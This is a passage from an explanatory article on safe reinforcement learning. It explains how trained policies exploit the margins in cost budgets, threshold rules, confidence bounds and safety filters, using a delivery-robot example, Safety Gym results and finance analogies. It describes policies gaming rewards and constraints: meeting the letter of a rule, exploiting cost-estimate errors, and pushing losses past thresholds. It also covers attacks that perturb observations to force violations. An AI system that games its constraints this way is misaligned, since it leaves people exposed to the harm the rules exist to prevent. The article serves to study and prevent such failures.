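# How learned policies exploit the conservative margins built into safety constraints

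## Safety constraints, margins and what it means to exploit them

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to raise that score. It learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions based on what it observes. Today the policy is usually a neural network. Researchers have trained policies this way to play Go, control robots and drive simulated cars.

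When a policy's mistakes could injure someone, engineers add a safety constraint, which limits what the policy may do to earn reward. Because sensors are imprecise, simulators leave things out and people move unpredictably, engineers usually leave a margin between what the constraint permits and what would do harm. Training tends to push the policy against this margin, because the actions it rules out would often have earned more reward. Engineers therefore need to know which designs still protect people after a policy has been optimized under them. They also need to know whether a margin enlarges the attack surface, meaning the parts of a system's behaviour that an outsider can influence to cause harm or failure.

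A delivery robot in an office building might earn reward for each parcel it drops off and lose a little for every second on the way. Its engineers want to prevent contact with people. They do not trust the robot to stop a centimetre short of someone's leg, so they require it to keep 0.5 m from people.

### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

The obvious way to enforce the rule is to subtract a penalty from the reward each time the robot comes too close. The release post for OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the problem with this approach using a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is profitable, and the designer can't directly tell what collision rate a given fine will produce. Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly notes that a penalty of 100 for a collision does not rule collisions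 out if the agent expects to gain more by risking them. OpenAI's alternative is to choose the acceptable collision rate first and learn the fine during training.

The standard model for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book. An ordinary Markov decision process lists the states a system can be in, the actions open to it, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the reward. The constrained version adds a cost, a number that counts or weighs unsafe events and stays separate from the reward. For the robot, the cost *c* is 1 in every time step it spends within 0.5 m of a person and 0 otherwise. The problem is then

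$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c_t\Big].$$

Here π is the policy, 𝔼 is the average over many runs, and γ is a discount factor, usually a little below one, that makes later events count for less. The cost budget, *d*, is the most expected cost that the policy may incur. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still states the problem in these terms. The limit applies to an average. For example, suppose each trip lasts 1,000 steps and there is no discounting. A robot that keeps its distance on thirty-nine trips but stays too close to someone for the whole of the fortieth has an average cost of 25, the same as a robot with 25 close steps on every trip.

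Most practical training methods turn the constraint back into an adjustable fine, the Lagrange multiplier λ:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\big).$$

The algorithm improves the policy against the current λ, measures the cost, and corrects λ by a small step of size η. If the cost exceeds *d*, λ rises. If the cost is below *d*, the policy is safer than the budget requires, so λ falls and unsafe events are penalized less. Bista describes the multiplier λ as a "learned price of constraint violation". If λ changes too slowly, the policy violates the constraint for long stretches, while if it changes too fast, the policy becomes overcautious. Nothing in the method prevents violations while λ is still settling.

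### Safety Gym, the common test bed

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, proposed the constrained formulation as a standard for the field and introduced Safety Gym to test it. Safety Gym has three simulated robots (a point, a wheeled car and a four-legged "Doggo") that must reach a goal, press buttons or push a box. They must avoid forbidden circles on the floor, fragile vases, pillars and moving objects called gremlins, and the simulator rearranges the layout for every episode. Each step with any unsafe interaction adds 1 to the cost. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the paper sets *d* to 25, so a policy may spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe. Across the 18 constrained environments, a standard algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier earned about a quarter of the reward of its unconstrained version and removed about 97% of the cost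 above the limit.

Many of the field's experiments still use Safety Gym or its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, and the limit of 25 remains common. It has no particular safety meaning. Ray and colleagues left the threshold to the human designer, and Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that practitioners often pick it arbitrarily. Yet the choice largely determines how the trained robot behaves. With the basic multiplier update and a limit of 25, Spoor and colleagues measured final costs of 19.9, 25.5, 26.7 and 25.4 on four navigation tasks. With a limit of 10, the costs were 9.6, 9.1, 7.8 and 8.9. A more elaborate update rule was less dependable, with a final cost of 27.5 on one task where the limit was 10.

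In the same experiments, loosening the limit from 10 to 25 raised the reward from 6.6 to 22.8 on a task of reaching goals, but made almost no difference on a task of driving in circles (42.4 against 41.8). The pressure to use up a margin can therefore differ greatly between tasks, even when the margins are the same size.

### Slack, and five places to put a margin

Slack is the amount by which a policy stays under the limit. If the robot is allowed 25 close steps per trip and takes 10, the slack is 15. The margin is the further distance between the limit and the harm, though in practice people often treat the two as one cushion. A constraint is active when the best permitted policy has no slack. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in finite problems, this happens whenever every policy with the highest unconstrained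 reward would break the limit.

Designers put margins in five places, and one system may have several. The simplest is the cost budget. If the building's managers could accept 30 close steps per trip, the engineers might set *d* at 25, leaving a margin of five.

A threshold rule sets a limit on a measured quantity, as the robot's 0.5 m rule does. The limit can also apply to a probability or a quantile. Ray and colleagues mention chance constraints, which cap the probability that total cost reaches a given level, and constraints on conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over the worst runs, which make up a chosen fraction of all runs. The designer builds caution into these rules by choosing the level, the probability or the fraction.

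Confidence bounds account for error in the quantities a system has to estimate. The robot can only estimate how far away someone is, so its engineers can put an interval around the estimate, wide enough to contain the true distance with, say, 95% probability. They then apply the rule to the pessimistic end of the interval. If a person appears to be 0.8 m away, give or take 0.2 m, the robot treats them as 0.6 m away.

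Under a worst-case assumption, the designer specifies a range of disturbances, called the perturbation set, and requires the constraint to hold for every disturbance in it, regardless of its probability. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) defines such a set for sensor readings as a ball of radius ε around the true state. If ε is 10 cm, the guarantee covers any error up to 10 cm in any direction, but no larger error.

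The fifth place is between the policy and the motors. A safety filter, also called a shield or run-time assurance, checks each proposed action and replaces it when it judges the action unsafe. The aim, in the account of Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, is that a system which starts inside a set of safe states never leaves it. One common design uses a barrier function *h*, which measures how far the system is from the edge of that set, and limits how quickly *h* may shrink. In Bista's version for discrete time steps the condition is

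$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t),$$

where *x* is the state and η is now a number between 0 and 1. Let *h* be the robot's distance from the nearest person minus 0.5 m, and let η be 0.2. At a distance of 1 m, *h* is 0.5, and after the next step it must still be at least 0.4, so the gap may close by at most 10 cm. From 0.6 m it may close by only 2 cm. The filter slows the robot well before the line, and that early start is a margin on top of the half metre. A policy trained behind such a filter can come to rely on it.

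### Four things that pass for exploitation

A policy exploits a margin when it gains reward in a way that removes the protection the designer wanted from the margin, whether or not it breaks the written constraint. "Exploit" does not imply intent here. Training makes high-scoring actions more likely, and *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) points out that the agent optimizes only the score, not the purpose behind it. People use "exploit" for four different situations.

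The robot has a budget of 25 close steps and uses all 25. Researchers disagree about whether this is a problem. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer, and that the limit *d* marks that point. On that view, leaving part of the budget unused gives up reward for no useful gain in safety. Fan and colleagues use this idea in a training method that deliberately raises a policy's cost when it is below the limit. On the one Safety-Gymnasium task they tried, their method earned more reward than two methods that were more cautious.

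Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that a positive budget suits soft costs such as battery drain or wear, but not collisions by a robot working near people, where no number is acceptable. They say a limit like 25 confuses the problem statement with a tuning parameter, and they require zero cost instead. Liu and colleagues worry that a policy exactly on the boundary has no room for sensor error, so a small disturbance can push it over.

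Both camps can be right, because they assume different things about the limit. Suppose the managers' real tolerance is 30 close steps per trip and the budget is 25, but the robot's detector misses one close step in three and nobody knows it. An older, hand-tuned controller logged 10 close steps per trip, so the true figure was 15, which was within tolerance. A newly trained policy logs 25, which is within its budget, but the true figure is 37.5. The margin of five steps was always too small to cover the detector's error, and the old controller stayed within tolerance only because it left much of its budget unused. Using that slack is harmless if the limit is the true limit and close steps are counted accurately. It is exploitation if the slack was covering an error that no one had modelled, though the training log looks the same in both cases.

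**Exploiting errors in an estimate.** Many systems rely on a cost critic, a learned function that predicts the future cost of an action. Suppose the robot's critic underestimates the danger in a corridor with glass partitions, where people appear late. A search for fast routes with low predicted cost will find routes that really are safe, but also the glass corridor. This can happen even if the critic doesn't underestimate cost on average, because the search favours the options whose cost it does underestimate. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It counts as exploitation because the predicted cost stays within the budget while the real cost exceeds it. It can also result directly from using up slack. Fan and colleagues' practical algorithm steers towards the limit using a learned estimate of the cost, and they make no general claim that the estimate is unbiased. Their convergence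 proofs assume the exact value.

**Meeting the letter of the rule.** The robot can also exploit the constraint while staying within its written budget, even when every measurement is correct. A step at 5 cm from a person has a cost of 1, the same as a step at 45 cm. Getting past someone in a narrow passage with three quick steps at 5 cm therefore has a lower total cost than taking ten careful steps at 45 cm, but it brings the robot much closer to the contact that the rule exists to prevent. Safety Gym's costs have this all-or-nothing form by default.

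Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints merely move the problem of specifying what people want from the reward to the cost. They answer that engineers can learn costs from human judgments just as they learn rewards, and that a cost for striking a human carries over from one task to the next. This answer helps more with deciding which events to count than with deciding how to count them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a flawed reward. In the cleaning gridworld, an agent trained on a deliberately flawed reward found two ways to game it. A constraint aimed at those exploits eliminated them from the final policy, but it could be written only after someone had discovered them.

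**Attacks from outside.** Anyone who knows about the half-metre rule can hold up the robot by standing in its way, and two people can pin it in a corner without touching it. The policy gains no reward from this, so it is an attack on the system, not exploitation by the policy. An attacker can also make use of the policy's own training. Liu and colleagues do this by altering what a policy observes, within a perturbation set, to raise its reward. An optimal policy already earns the most reward possible within the constraint, so an attacker who raises its reward at all has made it break the constraint. An operator who monitors only deliveries will see this as an improvement.

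## Cost budgets: why the best permitted policy leaves no slack

Of the five kinds of margin, the cost budget is the clearest example of how optimization uses up slack. Suppose one policy's average cost is below the budget, and another policy earns more reward but exceeds the budget. The robot could follow the first policy on most trips and the second on a few. Its average reward would rise, and if it used the second policy rarely enough, its average cost would stay within the budget. So the first policy isn't the best one permitted.

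### The boundary theorem

Fan and colleagues prove this for discounted problems with finitely many states and actions. They consider all stationary policies, which choose an action, possibly at random, based only on the current state. The theorem applies when at least one policy stays within the budget and no policy with the highest unconstrained reward does. (Liu and colleagues call such problems "tempting".) Every best permitted policy then has an expected cost of exactly *d*.

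The proof describes a policy by how it divides its time. The occupancy measure of a policy π is the share of discounted time it spends in state *s* taking action *a*:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t=s,\,a_t=a).$$

Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares:

$$J_r(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a), \qquad J_c(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a).$$

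Any weighted average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some third policy. In each state, that policy chooses each action with probability proportional to the action's averaged share.

Now suppose that a best permitted policy π\* has slack, so that its cost is below *d*. Let π₁ be a policy with the highest unconstrained reward. By assumption its cost is above *d*. Its reward must also be higher than that of π\*. If the two were equal, π\* would itself have the highest unconstrained reward while staying within the budget, which the conditions exclude. Give π₁ a weight *w* between 0 and 1, give π\* the rest, and call the resulting policy π_w. Then

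$$J_r(\pi_w) = (1-w)\,J_r(\pi^*) + w\,J_r(\pi_1) > J_r(\pi^*),$$

$$J_c(\pi_w) = (1-w)\,J_c(\pi^*) + w\,J_c(\pi_1) \le d \quad\text{whenever}\quad w \le \frac{d-J_c(\pi^*)}{J_c(\pi_1)-J_c(\pi^*)}.$$

The last fraction is positive because π\* has slack. Some positive *w* therefore gives a permitted policy that earns more than the best permitted policy. This is a contradiction, so the slack must be zero.

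Suppose the delivery robot has a careful policy with reward 10 and cost 5, and a hurried one with reward 20 and cost 45. With a budget of 25, the largest allowed weight on the hurried policy is (25 − 5)/(45 − 5), or one half. The even mixture has an average reward of 15 and an average cost of exactly 25, so it gains a quarter of a unit of reward for each unit of slack the careful policy left. But if the robot chooses between the policies by tossing a coin before each trip, on average half of its trips cost 45, which is 20 over the budget.

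Suppose also that the sensors record only 75% of the true cost, and that harm begins at a true cost of 30. The mixture's recorded cost of 25 is then a true cost of 33.3, which is enough to cause harm. A controller that happened to stop at a recorded cost of 20 would have a true cost of 26.7 and do no harm. As with the robot's faulty detector, only the unused slack made up for the measurement error.

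### Policies that leave slack anyway

Trained policies often stop short of their cost limits, and one reason is that incurring more cost may not increase the reward. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, gave a simulated car separate budgets for entering hazard zones, touching vases and setting vases in motion. When they raised only the budget for touching vases from 0 to 25, the car's average contact cost barely changed, from 0.34 to 0.38. When they raised only the budget for moving vases by the same amount, the cost of moving them rose from 1.67 to 5.16 and the reward rose from −0.33 to 6.58. The car learned to use extra budget where it helped reach the goal, and otherwise barely used it.

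Another reason is that the designer may not be able to use the mixture. If the robot's software doesn't allow random choices, and the careful and hurried policies are the only two available, the best permitted policy is the careful one and 20 units of budget go unused. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) note in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that the best policy under a constraint may have to be random. Fan and colleagues extend their theorem only to policy classes that can reach the same reward as the best permitted policy overall, which a neural network may or may not be able to do. Even if it can, the mixing argument doesn't carry over to its parameters, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their behaviour. Training may stall at a poor solution with slack left over.

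For these reasons, the theorem is more useful as a warning about the direction of training than as a forecast of where each run will end. An engineer can't count on slack that exists only because the optimizer was weak. A better algorithm, a larger network or a longer run may remove it, and the policy will still satisfy the written constraint.

### What an average hides

The coin-tossing robot meets its budget by pairing very cautious trips with bad ones. Moghimi and Ávila Pires warn that optimal policies under an average constraint can take this form, and their experiments show how far a trained policy can go in that direction. On a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a car drives to goals, they compared the usual rule, which limits average cost to 25, with a rule that penalizes only the amount by which an episode exceeds 25:

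$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\;C-25)\big]\le 0,$$

where *C* is the total cost of one episode. In practice they allow a small tolerance. Under the second rule a cheap episode can't pay for an expensive one. They tried each rule in two ways, first with a single policy trained to handle any budget from 0 to 30, then with a policy trained for the budget of 25 alone.

| Training | Rule | Reward | Mean cost | Episodes over 25 | Mean cost of those episodes |
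|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any budget | Average | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Any budget | Excess only | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Budget of 25 | Average | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Budget of 25 | Excess only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

All four policies satisfied the average constraint, but the two trained on the average broke the limit in about a third of their episodes, typically by a wide margin. Avoiding these violations reduced the reward by 2% in the first comparison and 18% in the second, so the loss from protecting individual episodes depends heavily on how the policy was trained. The policies in these experiments also observe their remaining budget. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses the same information to rule out actions that would exceed the budget. Other designers limit a quantile of the cost instead of its mean.

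An average also hides how costs fall within an episode. Twenty-five brief brushes with different people cost the robot as much as one stretch of 25 steps pressed up against the same person. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the usual measure treats rare severe events like frequent mild ones. They propose a second measure, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For a batch *D* of episodes collected during training,

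$$\mathrm{EMCC}=\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{\ell_\tau}{T_\tau}\Big],$$

where $\ell_\tau$ is the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in episode τ and $T_\tau$ is the length of the episode. An EMCC of 0.5 means that, in the worst episode of a typical batch, the agent spent half its time in a single unsafe stretch.

Cost rate and EMCC can give very different comparisons of the same algorithms. One small task rewards an agent for approaching the centre of a forbidden circle. In its hardest version, the algorithms CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11 per step during training, but their EMCC values in the last third of training were 0.20 and 0.50, respectively. On a Safety-Gymnasium task, the algorithm SAC-Lag had about twice the cost rate of TRPO-Lag (0.33 against 0.17) but a much lower EMCC in the last third of training (0.21 against 0.58). Each figure is an average over only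 three training runs.

EMCC has limitations too. On another version of the circle task, TRPO-Lag learned to drive straight through the forbidden region. It finished with a cost of 9.39 against a limit of 5, but because it crossed quickly, it still had the lowest EMCC of the five algorithms in the last third of training. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC alongside the cost curve. EMCC also measures duration, not severity, so the robot's quick squeeze past someone in a narrow passage would score well on it too.

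### Violations that cancel out during training

Lagrangian training can also average costs over time, because one policy's violation may offset another's caution. Each of the robot's two policies scores its reward minus λ times the difference between its cost and the budget of 25. At λ = 0.25, the careful policy scores 10 − 0.25 × (5 − 25) = 15, and the hurried policy scores 20 − 0.25 × (45 − 25) = 15. If λ drops slightly, the hurried policy scores higher. The robot then exceeds the budget by 20, which raises λ until the careful policy scores higher. That policy stays 20 under the budget, so λ falls and the cycle repeats. The average cost is 25, although neither policy has a cost of 25.

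Theorists measure the damage done during learning by regret, the total shortfall over *K* episodes. If the algorithm uses policy $\pi_k$ in episode *k*, the weak measures for reward and for constraint violation are

$$R_{\text{weak}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_k)\big), \qquad V_{\text{weak}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_c(\pi_k)-d\big).$$

The strong measures count only the positive terms. Writing $[x]_+$ for the larger of *x* and 0,

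$$R_{\text{strong}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_r(\pi^*)-J_r(\pi_k)\big]_+, \qquad V_{\text{strong}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_c(\pi_k)-d\big]_+.$$

If the robot alternates between its two policies for 1,000 episodes, both weak measures come to exactly zero, as though it had followed the best permitted policy throughout. The strong violation is 10,000, because 500 episodes exceed the budget by 20 each. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) likewise point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that an algorithm can have zero weak regret and be unsafe every second episode. This is also a practical danger because engineers usually deploy the last policy, which here costs either 5 or 45 depending on when they stop training.

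Efroni and colleagues identified the problem in 2020 and called it error cancellation. They analysed four algorithms for learning in an unknown environment, two of which solve a linear program over occupancy measures in every episode. For these two, they proved that both strong measures grow no faster than √*K*, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero. For the other two, which are Lagrangian, they could prove only weak bounds. This was a limitation because most practical methods are Lagrangian, and linear programs require a lot of computation when there are many states. They left open whether a Lagrangian method could do better.

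*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gave a partial answer with an algorithm called OptAug-CMDP. It reaches √*K* on both strong measures, but it needs a policy known to be strictly safe and a lower bound on that policy's slack. The algorithm runs this policy to gather data before it starts to explore.

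The 2024 algorithm does not need such a policy. It damps the cycle by adding two terms, one that rewards randomness in the policy and one that keeps the multiplier from swinging widely. Müller and colleagues proved that both strong measures then grow no faster than about *K*^0.93. In simulations with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, the undamped algorithm kept violating the constraint for as long as they ran it. A larger learning rate made its swings faster but not smaller.

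Zuo, Wang and He (2026) compare their algorithm, FlexDOME, with earlier ones in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*. The table adds the 2020 linear-programming method to their comparison. The rates omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Algorithm | Strong reward regret | Strong violation | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | √*K* | √*K* | Solves a linear program in every episode |
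| OptAug-CMDP | √*K* | √*K* | Needs a known safe policy and its slack |
| CPD-PO, OMDPD | √*K* | √*K* | No convergence guarantee for the last policy |
| RPD-OE (Müller and colleagues, 2024) | *K*^0.93 | *K*^0.93 | Slow |
| UOpt-RPGP | *K*^(6/7) | *K*^(6/7) | Slow |
| FlexDOME | *K*^(5/6) | Nearly constant | Gives up reward while its margin is large |

The differences are large over long runs. After a million episodes, √*K* is 1,000 and *K*^0.93 is about 380,000.

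FlexDOME keeps its violation low by deliberately creating slack. In episode *k* it trains against the limit *d* − *m_k*, where the margin *m_k* shrinks roughly as *k*^(−1/6). Zuo and colleagues choose this schedule so that the margin shrinks no faster than the errors it has to cover. At this rate, the margin in the millionth episode is still about a tenth of its initial size.

To find how much reward the margin sacrifices, they reverse the mixing argument. They start from the best permitted policy and mix in just enough of a strictly safe policy to lower the cost by the margin. For the robot, a margin of 5 means replacing a quarter of the even mixture with the careful policy, which lowers the cost from 25 to 20 and the reward from 15 to 13.75.

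In experiments on random problems with 20 states, FlexDOME kept violations near zero, while the other two algorithms tested kept oscillating. With a fixed limit, it earned slightly less reward than UOpt-RPGP. But the experiments used the theoretical margin multiplied by 10⁻⁵, because the full margin made the algorithm too cautious. They therefore support the idea of a shrinking margin more than the size of margin that the proof requires.

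None of these guarantees rules out the coin-tossing robot. Even the strong measures use $J_c(\pi_k)$, which averages the cost over all the episodes that policy $\pi_k$ could produce. An algorithm that settled on the even mixture would have a strong violation of zero from then on, even though half its trips would still have a cost of 45.

### Unused budget as waste and as reserve

Researchers who design boundary-seeking methods treat slack as reward left on the table. Fan and colleagues call theirs Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient (BSPG). Let $g_r$ and $g_c$ be the directions in which small changes to the network's parameters raise reward and cost fastest. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, each ideal update moves the parameters along

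$$\Big(g_r-\frac{\langle g_r,g_c\rangle}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}\,g_c\Big)\;-\;\kappa\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big)\frac{g_c}{\lVert g_c\rVert}.$$

The part in brackets raises reward without changing cost, at least for small steps. The second part moves the cost towards *d*, lowering it when the policy is over budget and raising it when the policy has slack, with a strength set by κ. An ordinary Lagrange multiplier can't do this, because once it has fallen to zero, further slack has no effect on training.

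Their case for spending slack rests on a local version of the theorem. If the directions of rising reward and rising cost broadly agree, a policy with slack *s* can use a fraction β of it and gain about

$$\beta\, s\,\frac{\langle g_r,g_c\rangle}{\lVert g_c\rVert^2}.$$

The last factor is the exchange rate between cost and reward. At the robot's rate of 0.25, using half of a slack of 20 would add 2.5 to the reward. Fan and colleagues stress that the rate varies, so the amount of slack does not by itself show how much reward a policy is missing. But the pull towards the boundary in their update does not depend on the rate. On a task where the highest-reward policy is already within the budget, the update would keep raising the cost without increasing the reward.

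They ran one test, on SafetyPointGoal1, a task where a simple robot moves to goals. BSPG stayed close to the limit and got more reward than CRPO and ESPO, which were more cautious. They report the result as training curves without numerical scores and don't claim that the ranking holds on other tasks.

*Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization* (Ma, Ji and Gao, 2024) alternates between raising reward under the current budget and lowering cost at the current reward, adjusting the budget as it goes. On Safety-Gymnasium, the paper rates a result as better the higher its reward and the closer its cost is to the limit of 25, which treats the limit as a target rather than a maximum. By that standard, its best result on the car's goal task was a policy with reward 26.50 and cost 26.90, which is over the limit. The only one of the five methods that stayed within the limit, with a reward of 20.68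 and a cost of 21.02, came fourth on closeness.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization* that a strict limit early in training can trap a policy in a poor solution, such as a long detour around obstacles. They therefore loosen the constraint at first and tighten it later, leaving the final limit unchanged. The extra violations happen during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in an occupied building.

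The results of Moghimi and Ávila Pires are evidence against the idea that unused budget explains low reward. Their any-budget policy trained on excess cost left 14 of its 25 units of budget unused and earned a reward of 33.3, while the best earlier method they found that met the limit earned 29.08. Of their two policies trained on the average, the one with the lower cost earned more. With current algorithms, how a policy was trained can matter more than how much of the budget it spends.

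The argument for using up slack rests on three assumptions: the limit is the true one, costs are counted accurately, and only the average cost matters. Those who keep slack as a reserve doubt at least one of these. Zuo and colleagues doubt estimates made early in learning, and Liu and colleagues doubt sensor readings.

The boundary theorem implies that any reserve should be built into the limit itself, since training gives the policy no incentive to preserve a reserve that the constraint doesn't require. If sensors record 75% of the true cost, a limit of 22.5 would cap the robot's true cost at 30, the point where harm begins. A limit of 20 would cap it at 26.7 and reduce reward by 1.25. Both caps assume that the sensors keep recording 75%, but a policy trained for speed may come to favour routes where they record a smaller share.

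## Threshold rules: losses moved to where the rule does not look

A limit on average cost lets low-cost trips offset high-cost ones, so a designer may prefer to limit how often a trip's cost exceeds a threshold. The delivery robot's engineers could allow more than 25 close steps on at most 5% of trips. The coin-tossing robot would break this rule because it has 45 close steps on half its trips. But the rule limits only how many trips exceed 25 close steps, not by how much, so an optimizer can gain reward by making those trips worse.

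### Frequency, average and severity

Let *C* be the total cost of one run. The rule sets a level ℓ and a probability ε, and requires

$$\Pr(C>\ell)\le\varepsilon.$$

Banks call this a value-at-risk constraint. The value at risk (VaR) of a policy is the lowest level that its cost exceeds with probability at most ε, so the rule is the same as requiring a VaR of at most ℓ:

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\varepsilon(\pi)=\inf\{\eta:\Pr(C>\eta)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

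As Jung, Cho and colleagues (2022) point out in *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, a limit on expected cost can't guarantee a chosen probability of exceeding ℓ. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR), which banks also call expected shortfall, can. CVaR is the average cost over the worst share ε of runs:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\varepsilon(\pi)=\min_\eta\Big(\eta+\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\eta)\big]\Big).$$

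*Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) developed early learning algorithms for both VaR and CVaR limits.

Suppose a rule allows a loss above 10 in at most 5% of runs. Policy A loses 11 in 6% of runs and nothing in the rest, so it breaks the rule. Policy B loses 100 in 5% of runs and nothing in the rest, so it satisfies the rule, even though its average loss is 5 per run and Policy A's is 0.66.

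| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs costing more than 10 | 6% | 5% |
| Meets the threshold rule | No | Yes |
| Expected cost | 0.66 | 5 |
| VaR at 5% | 11 | 0 |
| CVaR at 5% | 11 | 100 |

The rule rejects A and accepts B, although B's expected cost is more than seven times A's. A CVaR limit of 10 would reject both policies, and a limit of 11 would accept only A. But CVaR is still an average over the worst 5% of runs. A policy that costs 1,000 in one run out of 2,000, and nothing otherwise, has a CVaR of exactly 10, because the high-cost run makes up only 1% of that worst 5% and the other runs in it cost nothing.

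### Why training pushes costs past the threshold

The mixing argument also applies to the rate of bad trips, so when more bad trips would earn more reward, the best permitted policy uses its whole 5% allowance. It also earns more reward if the bad trips are the ones where staying within 25 close steps would lose the most reward, such as trips through crowds.

After the 26th close step, the trip counts as bad, and further close steps don't affect the constraint. Suppose the robot then reaches a crowded lobby. Waiting for a gap would earn a reward of 10, while pushing through would earn 20 and add 300 close steps. If each close step carried a penalty of 0.25, pushing through would add 75 in penalties, so the robot would wait. Under the threshold rule, the extra steps carry no penalty, so the robot pushes through for the higher reward.

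### An investor who insures only the middling states

In *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, Basak and Shapiro (2001) solved a similar problem exactly, for an idealized investor instead of a trained network. The investor trades a bond and some stocks up to a deadline to maximize the expected utility of final wealth *W*, and each further dollar lost reduces utility by more than the last. The market is complete, which means the investor can trade to get any affordable pattern of wealth across the possible states of the economy. Each state has a price ξ, the cost per unit of probability of one more dollar in that state, and ξ is highest in the worst states.

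The rule requires final wealth to stay at or above a floor *F* with probability at least 1 − ε. When the rule binds, the best plan is

$$W=\begin{cases} I(y\xi) & \text{if } \xi<\xi_1\\ F & \text{if } \xi_1\le\xi<\xi_2\\ I(y\xi) & \text{if } \xi\ge\xi_2.\end{cases}$$

Here *I* is the inverse of marginal utility, *y* reflects how tight the investor's budget is, and ξ₁ is the price at which *I*(*y*ξ) equals the floor. States with prices above ξ₂ have a total probability of exactly ε. The investor pays to hold wealth at the floor in the middling states but not in the worst ones. Whatever the investor's tastes or wealth, the worst states are the ones to leave unprotected, because protection costs most there and the rule allows the investor to leave out states with a total probability of ε. The money for insuring the middling states comes partly from the worst states, where the investor ends up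 poorer than with no rule.

In one example that Basak and Shapiro chart, an investor with logarithmic utility starts with wealth of 1 and is allowed a 1% chance of ending below 0.9. Their formula implies that, without the rule, this investor would end below 0.9 about 28% of the time. The rule therefore prevents most moderate losses. But at the edge of the uninsured states, the investor's wealth falls abruptly from 0.90 to about 0.40, while an investor without the rule would still have about 0.45.

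For a standard family of utility functions, with a constant interest rate and a constant market price of risk, Basak and Shapiro prove that expected extreme losses are at least as large under the threshold rule as without it. In their numerical examples, losses in the worst states were 1% to 10% higher with the rule. They also tested a limit on the expected shortfall of wealth below the floor, valued at today's prices. Under that limit the investor partly insures the worst states, and losses there were often only a half to a tenth of those under the threshold rule. Their examples are therefore better evidence that a threshold rule fails to prevent disasters than that it makes them much worse. The shortfall limit closely resembles the rule on excess cost that Moghimi and Ávila Pires tried on a simulated car, since both count the size of each breach.

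The threshold also encourages gambling before the deadline. When wealth is close to the edge of the uninsured states, the investor holds more stock than they would without the rule, because a rise in price would bring wealth back to the floor. The investor never does this under the expected-loss limit. These results depend on the market model. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013) found in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options* that sudden price jumps move the investor towards full insurance, which eases the problem.

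### A trader who doesn't mind extreme losses

Basak and Shapiro's investor at least dislikes deep losses. A trader may not, if the worst that can happen to them personally is losing their job. Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, model this with a utility function *u* that falls more slowly than losses grow. Below some level of wealth *x*,

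$$u(x)>-c\,|x|^{\eta}, \qquad 0<\eta<1.$$

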